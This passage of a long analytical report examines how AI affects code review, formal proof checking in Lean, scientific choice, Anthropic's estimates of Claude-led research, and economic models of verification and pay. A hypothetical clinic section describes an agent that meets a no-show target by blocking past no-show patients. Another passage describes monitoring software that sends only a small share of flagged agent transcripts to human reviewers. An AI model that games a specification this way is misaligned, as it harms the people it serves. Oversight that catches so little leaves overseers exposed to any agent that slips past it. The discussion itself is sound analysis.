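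The study's measure of quality is weaker. It counts "smells", which are warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one, compared with 78–94% of reviews that involved AI. Most of the difference comes from one smell, having the same reviewer on at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that reviews every change will always trigger it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no mix of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality, but they didn't measure how many defects escaped review.

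They also found that people did less once an agent had gone first. In 75–95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and somebody then merged the change. That reply may have been sensible, but it could also reflect automation bias.

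*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had either no recorded review or reviews only from agents. Some maintainers read changes without commenting, so the share that no person read is probably lower.

### A survey of who reviews what

AI review has also become common inside companies, and it covered most pull requests at the firm that doubled its output. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, paid for the survey.

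In the same survey, however, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. If people do both, the tool may not reduce their work, which would fit the survey results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

Checking what a tool flags catches false alarms, but not the faults the tool missed. To find those, someone has to review changes that passed, or at least count the defects that reach users. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track such defects, so most of these organisations would have trouble telling whether automated review had let more defects through.

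Respondents also disagreed about who should answer for such code. If one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% said the person who requested the change should be accountable, and 14% said the person who approved it.

CodeRabbit benefits if engineering leaders think that review is overwhelmed and that agents shouldn't check their own work, though it does seem to follow its own advice. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their changes until their record improves.

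### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps only with faults that the first one missed. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of faults, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, the reviewers miss faults independently. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same ones, so the second adds nothing.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
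|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will both miss 9% of them if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 19.5%, more than twice as many. For reviewers who each miss only 10%, the same correlation raises the share from 1% to 5.5%, more than five times as many. So as automated reviewers improve, a firm that makes them independent prevents a larger proportion of the faults that would otherwise get through.

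Anthropic's analysis allows a very rough estimate of the correlation between the bugs people miss and the bugs machines miss. The automated reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. If people and the reviewer each miss 30% of all bugs, that implies a correlation of about 0.5, since an independent reviewer would have missed only 30% of the bugs that people had missed. But the 30% figures are assumptions, and bugs that cause incidents may be unusually hard to spot.

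A firm that already plants known faults to test its reviewers could use those faults to measure the correlation directly. Suppose it planted 100 faults and two reviewers missed 30 each, including 20 that both missed. That would also put r at about 0.5, and the firm would know that a second reviewer of this kind was worth much less than it seemed.

### Making checks more independent

The easiest step is to hide the author's reasoning from the reviewer. In the Bun port, each reviewer was a separate copy of Claude that saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong. This should stop a persuasive explanation from misleading both author and reviewer, but they are still the same model. If Claude tends to miss the difference between assertions in Zig and Rust, two more copies may well miss it too.

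A different company's model probably has somewhat different blind spots, but it is uncertain how different, since models learn from much of the same text. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* describes a student who consulted a second model and kept getting similar answers. Even when the models differ, they may rely on the same misleading code comment or the same tests.

Different kinds of evidence should help more than different readers of the same code. In Regehr's work on the compiler, for example, Claude wrote the code and Codex repaired it, but neither decided whether it was correct. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, while tests with Csmith compare the results of two compilers. Both methods test a compiler by running the programs it compiles, so neat code and a convincing explanation don't help it pass.

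For a dangerous change, Bhati suggests combining static analysis, tests by both agents and people, approval from someone who owns that part of the program, and a trial release to a few users. Gathering more kinds of evidence takes more time and computing, but most kinds don't use reviewers' attention.

All of these checks can still miss the same error if they rely on the same wrong specification. If the issue for the export button in the first section specified every row but the user wanted only this year's records, the wrong export could pass the tests, the review and the comparison with an older program.

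### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can automate more of their checking than programmers can. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean's creator explains in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that the check relies on a small trusted core, and that other programs can check the finished proof independently. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust the author or know whether the author is a person.

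The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says machine-checked proofs solve a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. Because Lean checks each proof, strangers can prove separate parts of a large theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager.

Until recently, the main obstacle was writing proofs in such detail. The classification of finite simple groups was an extreme case. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to Scientific American, the full proof takes up some 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors. At 20 pages a day, a mathematician would need about three working years to read it once. In a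 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise the proof, but a good challenge for AI.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof in 24 days. The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

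Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains how the startup's system handles a problem. Researchers describe the problem in ordinary language, a model translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. Mathematicians then write an explanation for other people.

### A sign error in 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model, reporting progress on 372 unsolved problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

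That leaves about 400 manuscripts without such code. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, checking them all would take about eight working years. For the manuscripts that have such code, a computer can do most of the checking.

The three withdrawals came from one wrong sign. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and led to the withdrawal of two others that used a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and some to correct a statement. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a low rate, but it covers only the first day. The shared mistake also shows that hundreds of papers from one model can't be counted as independent results. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, so formal checking would probably have caught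 the error before publication.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Lean can check that a proof supports a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups years before anyone had a formal proof. The theorem takes only a few lines, but it depends on definitions of every family of groups on the list and of 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, and somebody has to check all of those definitions.

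Some mistakes in the definitions would make the proof fail. If an error left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But if an error made the definition so broad that every finite group counted as sporadic, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. People therefore need to look hardest for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. This is much less work than reading 15,000 pages, though it takes someone who knows the subject well.

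They should also check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn's project included an axiom that lets Lean accept any claim without proof, which was useful for recording statements whose proofs nobody had formalised yet. A file that relied on that axiom would pass without proving anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this check takes seconds.

The risk is greater when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since it could write an easier statement than the one intended without anyone noticing. Readers need to see the formal statement to rule this out. In February 2026, Zulip users discussing an announced "formal proof" of a physics result couldn't tell what the proof was or what language it was in (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

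Programmers can use formal proof too. A proof that an export always contains every row would hold for accounts of any size, which no number of tests could establish. But it wouldn't show that the export left out other customers' data, which is a separate requirement. Most software also has requirements that are hard to state this precisely, such as being easy to use.

### Which results deserve attention?

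A correct proof can still leave people without the understanding they wanted. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, asked Lean's users to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. Scholze got the assurance he had asked for, but someone who wants to use the same idea on another problem needs to know why it works.

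Some mathematicians object to how AI companies choose what to prove. The day after OpenAI posted its manuscripts, a campaign group of professional mathematicians complained that nobody in the field had asked for the work, 金融界 reports. The group called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement.

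The complaint is weaker for problems that mathematicians posed themselves, since they presumably wanted answers. But people often pose a problem hoping that solving it will lead to new methods, and a correct answer that nobody has time to study may contribute little. Lean verifies proofs regardless of how important the results are, so mathematicians still have to choose which of the 372 results to read first.

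## Specifying, designing and choosing what to do

Even if machines could check every program and proof perfectly, people would still have to decide which programs to write and which theorems to prove. Before the work starts, people specify it and decide how its parts fit together. Afterwards, they choose among results that may all be correct. Companies tend to leave these decisions to senior staff. At Anthropic, a new engineer fixes a bug that someone else has described, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

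Agents can now do much of the work in the middle of that range. On the most open-ended tasks, where engineers weren't sure what the answer would look like, Claude's success rate at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so a session could succeed even if the user had asked for the wrong thing.

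### Meeting the specification and missing the point

Suppose a clinic books 1,000 appointments a week, patients miss 120 of them, and hundreds more people are on a waiting list. The manager asks an agent to change the booking software so that patients miss fewer than 8% of appointments. The agent finds that people with a record of missed appointments account for 200 of the bookings and miss 30% of those, while everyone else misses 7.5%. It blocks people with such a record from booking and offers their places to others on the waiting list.

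Patients now miss 75 appointments a week, or 7.5%, so the software meets its specification. But the clinic turns away 200 people a week, 140 of whom would have come. Some of them may have missed earlier appointments because they were too ill to travel or had no car.

Checking the code against the specification wouldn't catch this, since the code does what the manager asked for. Someone who knows the clinic would probably object at once. A good current agent might well object too, because this side effect is easy to foresee, but others are harder to spot. If the manager adds a rule that everyone must be able to book, the software could offer the blocked patients only 7 a.m. appointments. People often can't list everything they want in advance, and recognise an unwanted result only when they see it. Mathematicians have similar trouble when they check whether a formal statement means what they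 intended.

An agent also lacks much of what its user knows. One engineer Anthropic interviewed in 2025 knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude wouldn't know by default, and sometimes found it easier to do a task without Claude than to perfect the instructions. Writing detailed instructions makes more sense when many tasks can share them. Jarred Sumner spent three hours on translation rules for Bun that covered 1,448 files, or about seven seconds per file.

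### How the parts fit together

A program's architecture is how it is divided into parts, what each part does and how the parts exchange information. Suppose the clinic opens a second branch, and an agent gives each branch its own copy of the patient records. This works until a patient visits both branches, after which the reminders, prescriptions and bills all need extra code to reconcile the two copies. Reviewers who read one change at a time could approve each addition without noticing that a single shared record would have avoided them all.

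Agents make some design mistakes easier to undo. If they can translate half a million lines of code in 11 days, a team can try a design and replace it later. Other mistakes are still hard to undo. The clinic would still have to merge two sets of records that disagree about a patient's allergies, and a pharmacy may have built its own software around the old design.

In 2025 Anthropic's staff mostly kept high-level design for themselves, and they reported the smallest productivity gains in that work. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented but inexperienced colleague. Even so, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use at the company in six months. That figure doesn't show how many design decisions Claude made, because it would include sessions where an engineer asked for options and then chose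 one.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a patient will turn up. Judgement means working out how good or bad the result of each action would be in each situation, which they call its payoff. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of judgement, but it covers much of what a manager does when choosing a project. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), they treat AI as an improvement in prediction and examine how this affects the value of judgement.

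Suppose the clinic stops blocking patients and sends taxis instead. A taxi costs $20 and always gets the patient there. Half the appointments are urgent, and attendance at each is worth $60 to the clinic. The other half can wait, so the clinic loses nothing when a patient misses one. Patients miss 12% of each kind.

Without predictions, a taxi for an urgent patient prevents a missed appointment only 12% of the time, so it is worth $7.20 on average. That is less than it costs, so the clinic shouldn't send any taxis and gains nothing from knowing which appointments are urgent. If an AI model identifies the 120 patients who won't come, the clinic can gain $1,200 by sending taxis to all of them. If it can also tell which appointments are urgent, it sends only 60 taxis and gains $2,400. The predictions have therefore raised the value of this judgement from nothing to $1,200 a week.

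| Weekly gain | $20 taxi, no prediction | $20 taxi, prediction | $5 taxi, no prediction | $5 taxi, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic doesn't know which appointments are urgent | $0 | $1,200 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Clinic knows | $0 | $2,400 | $1,100 | $3,300 |

Prediction and judgement are complements when a taxi costs $20, since each is worth more with the other, but they partly replace each other when it costs $5. At $5, knowing which appointments are urgent is worth $1,100 without predictions, because the clinic can afford to send a taxi to every urgent patient. With predictions it is worth only $300, because the clinic already avoids most of the wasted journeys. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also find that the two are complements only under some conditions, in their case when judgement isn't too difficult. So adding predictions doesn't always make judgement more valuable. In this example,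 it does when acting on a prediction is expensive.

### When a machine can learn the payoffs

If the clinic's nurses have sorted 50,000 past appointments into urgent and routine, a model could learn from the patients' records to predict how a nurse would sort the next one. This piece of judgement would then become another prediction.

Learning from past choices works best when the same kind of choice comes up often, when the records contain what the nurses knew, and when somebody later finds out whether the choices were right. If nurses tended to give urgent slots to whoever complained most, a model that copied them would do the same. Past choices are also a poor guide when people change their minds about what they want.

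Deciding whether to close the clinic's emergency service is much harder to learn, because the clinic may face that decision only once. A model could use similar decisions elsewhere to predict the effect on waiting times and deaths. But the decision also depends on how local people weigh a longer journey against better care, and they may disagree. A model might predict how they would vote, but most people would still expect to be asked.

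### Choosing among many drafts

When drafts are cheap, a person can ask for a hundred and use the best. The benefit depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ, and how well the chooser can tell good ones from bad ones. If quality follows a bell curve, the average gain over picking a draft at random is

r × s × E

where s is the standard deviation of quality, which measures how much the drafts differ, and r is the correlation between the chooser's ratings and the true quality. E is how far the best draft lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

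Suppose drafts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The value of r ranges from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for a perfect chooser. The noisy chooser in the table has an r of 0.5, and so picks the better of two random drafts about two-thirds of the time.

| Drafts to choose from | Perfect chooser | Noisy chooser | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 50 |
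| 100 | 75.1 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 66.2 | 50 |

The noisy chooser does about as well with 1,000 drafts as the perfect chooser does with ten. If each draft takes ten minutes to read, the noisy chooser needs 167 hours of reading and the perfect chooser needs less than two. Better judgement can produce the same gain with much less reading. With 100 drafts, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2.5 points, and the noisy chooser would need more than 400 drafts to gain as much.

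When ratings are noisy, the top-rated draft also tends to be worse than its rating suggests, because a draft can win through a lucky overestimate. If each rating is the true quality plus a random error, the winner among 100 drafts has an average rating of about 100 but an average true quality of 62.5. A team that planned around the rating would be disappointed, even though it had picked the most promising draft.

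More drafts help less if they are near-copies, which is likely when one model writes them all from the same instructions. Extra drafts can make the result worse if the chooser prefers a trait that tends to accompany poor quality, such as confident claims without evidence. If a few drafts are far better than a bell curve would predict, a good chooser gains much more than the table shows.

AI agents can sometimes use a reliable measurement to choose between options. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model tries a change, times it and repeats, so nobody has to judge which version is faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four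 to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original code was. People still have to choose mainly where no such measurement exists, or where it captures only part of what they want.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists have started to face this problem of choice. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

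A longer backlog can improve research, but only if scientists can tell which hypotheses are promising. Suppose a laboratory can test one hypothesis a month, and AI lengthens its list from ten to 100. In the selection example, a perfect chooser would gain about ten points from the longer list, the noisy chooser about five and a random chooser nothing. The survey also found a shift towards safer questions, which might mean that some scientists are choosing hypotheses that are easy to test over ones that matter more.

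Much of the shortage is in laboratories. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that machines can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. When experiments are expensive, it is more valuable to know which ones are worth running.

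Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

Scientists also have to decide what AI systems should work on. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every simulation and model call costs money, so someone has to choose which to run next and when to stop. The most useful simulation may be one with a dull result. For example, a simulation that could rule out a whole family of related materials might save a laboratory from making 50 of them.

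AI already influences what scientists decide to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring broad directions, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors work with OpenAI. Everyone in the sample had enrolled in the company's plan for academic researchers, so the results may not describe scientists who are less keen on AI.

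### Can models choose the next step?

In its most direct test of research judgement, Anthropic compared models' next steps with researchers' own at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. A separate Claude judged which step was better. The moments came from work on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

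With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Neither percentage shows that models generally choose better than researchers, since the models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher's next step was already strong. If a model won 64% of the decisions where a researcher was going astray and 20% of the rest, it would win more than half overall only if the researcher was going astray in over two-thirds of them.

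The judge also saw how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody tried the step the model suggested. A suggestion that sounded sensible in hindsight might have led to another dead end. Since the judge was Claude, it could have favoured reasoning like its own. The low win rate on strong moments shows that it didn't prefer every AI suggestion, but a smaller bias could remain.

Even a model that usually chooses worse than the researcher could be a useful adviser. A researcher who could always recognise the better of two steps would benefit from the model's suggestions at many of the points where their own choice was poor, and could ignore them where it was good. In practice, a researcher who has just made a poor choice may find it hard to recognise good advice to reverse it.

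Models do better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, all chosen by people. On each problem, a model designed experiments one after another and a fixed coding agent ran them. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the experts, equivalent to needing 2.3 times less computing for the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but improvement in their final scores has not accelerated in the same way.

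Choosing between research proposals seems harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. If the researchers' preferences were always right, someone who agreed with them 77% of the time would gain about 11.5 points by choosing from ten drafts in the earlier example, and Fable 5 would gain just under five.

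The gap could be different on ordinary proposals. Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, so 77% probably overstates how often researchers agree. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This is a fair test of whether models can predict what researchers will do, but a weaker test of taste, because an excellent idea that nobody published would score badly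 and a fashionable, mediocre one could score well.

### What it means for Claude to lead the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated each kind from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous).

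At level 3, AI does a meaningful share of the work under close guidance. At level 4, where Claude "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and monitors AI doing most of the task. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that these levels describe how people and AI divide the work, rather than how capable the AI is.

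At level 4, by definition, a person still gives the broad instruction, so Claude could in principle lead 100% of the work while people made every decision about what to work on. The measure is good evidence that people give Claude larger tasks with less guidance, but it doesn't show much about whether Claude could choose the tasks.

Managers may also hand over work because they are short of time, which would raise the figure without any change in the models. Claude rated the tasks, so the result would be skewed if it tends to overrate or underrate its own role. A consistent bias would distort the level more than the trend, and changes in rating probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close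 to full automation by the end of that year. To get there, Claude would also have to choose the tasks, and a trend in how much it leads can't show when it will be able to do that.

Automated systems already select some of the work that people review. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. Reviewers therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and how much they learn depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts.

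### Is research taste a lasting advantage?

Many people think humans will keep choosing which problems to work on, because the choice depends on what people care about. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* quotes a speaker, Wechsler, who said AI makes new problems tractable but "doesn't tell us what problems matter".

Braverman (2026) makes a related argument in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, written after AI proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Braverman argues that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and would prefer them to ask what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a final stronghold for human mathematicians. If that choice expresses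 what mathematicians value, no benchmark can show that a machine chooses better than they do.

This argument is strongest where people want to understand something for its own sake. It is weaker for a drug company choosing which protein to target. The company already knows it wants a drug that works, so its choice can turn out right or wrong, and a model could learn from the results. The phrase "research taste" covers both kinds of choice, which may be one reason people disagree about whether AI can acquire it.

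Anthropic doubts that taste limits progress as much as people suppose. It argues that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It also notes that models used to fail at other skills that seemed hard to define, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and later became good at them. But it accepts that more computing and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea.

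People could also keep their advantage in setting direction without slowing the work very much. Anthropic suggests that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5% and everything else becomes instant, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to 20 times. If having many more results to consider doubles the time people need to set direction, the limit is still ten times.

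METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether judgement is already slowing Anthropic down. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

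Such a large acceleration would be surprising if a shortage of human judgement were the main limit. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where judgement matters least, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also covers only the next year. A shortage of judgement could still appear later, once agents have done most of the experiments that are obviously worth doing.

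People might also keep the final say while using less and less of their own judgement. A scientist who asks an AI for ten research directions and picks one has made a choice, but the AI had already narrowed the options to those ten. If scientists usually take the first suggestion, the AI is doing most of the choosing.

A research funder could test this more directly by having a model choose some projects, having a panel of experts choose others, and picking the rest at random from the sound proposals. Several years later, assessors who didn't know how each project was chosen could compare the results. The random group would show whether, and by how much, the model or the panel did better than chance. By then, though, much newer models would probably have replaced the one tested.

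## How the division of labour and pay may change

Even if people keep checking agents' work and choosing between the results, the job may not employ many people or pay well. Employment and pay depend on how scarce good reviewers are, how much work each one can oversee, and what it would cost to replace them with machines. Three economic models each start from a different one of these factors and reach different conclusions about reviewers' pay.

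### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. In their simplest version, these are

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

cost to verify = wage × delay / experience

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and checks the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. The delay before a mistake becomes apparent ranges from milliseconds for code that won't compile to years for a bad investment. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

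Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $200 to draft a contract, and an agent would cost $400 for the same work. If computing power grows fourfold, the agent's cost falls to $100 and the firm automates the drafting. With a delay of 4 and experience of 8, verifying the draft also costs $100, within the firm's budget of $150. If the next generation of lawyers has only half the experience, verifying costs $200 and the firm can no longer afford it.

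The two comparisons create four regimes. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Verifying is affordable | Verifying costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe industrial zone (code with thorough tests) | Runaway risk zone (a ten-year business strategy) |
| Agent costs more than a person | Human artisan zone (repairing a boiler) | Pure tacit zone (settling a feud between business partners) |

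More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but not from right to left, so the runaway risk zone grows. Firms may use the unchecked work anyway if other people bear much of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that pay for measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, however difficult or prestigious the work is. They expect money to move to people who can verify work that can't be measured, and to people who accept liability when that work goes wrong. Verification can cost more as experts gain experience. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time each check takes but nearly triples their hourly wage, each check costs about 40% more.

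The argument that verification stays human is partly a matter of definition. Under this argument, a check counts as execution once it becomes measurable, for example because somebody has written a test for it. "Verification" then means whatever machines can't yet check, and there could eventually be very little of that. The argument itself suggests that the amount will shrink, because experts' corrections provide training data for later AI systems.

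They consider using AI to check AI, which would also make verification cheaper as computing power grows. They reject it because the two systems would share blind spots, and they assume the resulting penalty is large. For some work it probably is, but random tests and formal proofs can catch errors without relying on a second model's opinion.

The formula may also exaggerate the cost of checking slow decisions. It counts an expert's wage for the whole delay, on the grounds that the expert is liable throughout. But one person or firm can be liable for many decisions at once, as an insurer is. Catalini and colleagues haven't fitted the model to data, so it can't show how many tasks are in the runaway zone or how much more verifiers would earn.

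### How many workers an expert can support

In a knowledge hierarchy, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert. The economist Luis Garicano introduced the model in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to it.

Suppose a worker spends an hour on each problem, solves 80% of them and passes up the other 20%. The expert spends half an hour on each question, whether or not they know the answer. Each hour of a worker's time therefore takes up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 hours of the expert's, so the expert can support ten workers. In general,

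span of control = 1 / (time per question × share passed up)

where the time per question is a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. Like the fan-out formula for agents, this treats the expert's attention as the limit.

If the firm replaces the workers with agents that attempt ten problems an hour and fail on the same share, each agent passes two questions an hour to the expert. That fills the expert's time, so the span falls from ten workers to one agent. The team still attempts ten problems an hour, so the firm may save money on wages but gets no more done. The expert could support ten of these agents only if they passed on no more than 2% of problems, or if the expert answered each question in three minutes.

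The model assumes that workers know when they have failed. An agent may instead confidently return a wrong answer without asking for help. If the expert must check every answer to find the wrong ones, the share passed up is effectively 100%, and at half an hour each the expert can handle only two problems an hour. An agent that reliably recognises its own failures could therefore be worth more than one that fails somewhat less often.

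Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can work on problems alone with AI that can only advise people. The table shows the pay their model implies for the people who know least and most, using the values from their illustrations. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI 85%. A pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem in the time it takes to attempt one.

| AI available | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable |
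|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that works alone takes the worker's role. The least knowledgeable people have to compete with it, and they also get worse help, because the best experts switch to supervising AI. Some former workers become experts.

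Advanced AI can also take the expert's role, which pushes weaker human experts back into routine work but gives the least knowledgeable people better help. Whenever AI can work alone, people who know about as much as it does are among those who lose out. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than if it could also work alone.

The model suggests that coding agents, because they can work alone, will raise the pay of the most knowledgeable people and lower the pay of those who know only slightly more than the agents. As agents catch up with the best experts, fewer people will gain, and if AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would lose. The model assumes that there are more problems than people and agents together can attempt. Without that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

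Ranking people and AI on a single scale is another simplification, since an agent may know more than its reviewer about a programming language but much less about the customers. In the model in *The Turing Valley* (2024), people and AI know different things, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. A reviewer could then stay useful even if the agent were better at most of the work.

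### A ceiling on reviewers' pay

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all useful work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Some work limits growth because the economy can't keep expanding unless more of that work is done or its price rises without bound. This might include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Other work, which Restrepo calls supplementary, doesn't limit growth, and might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

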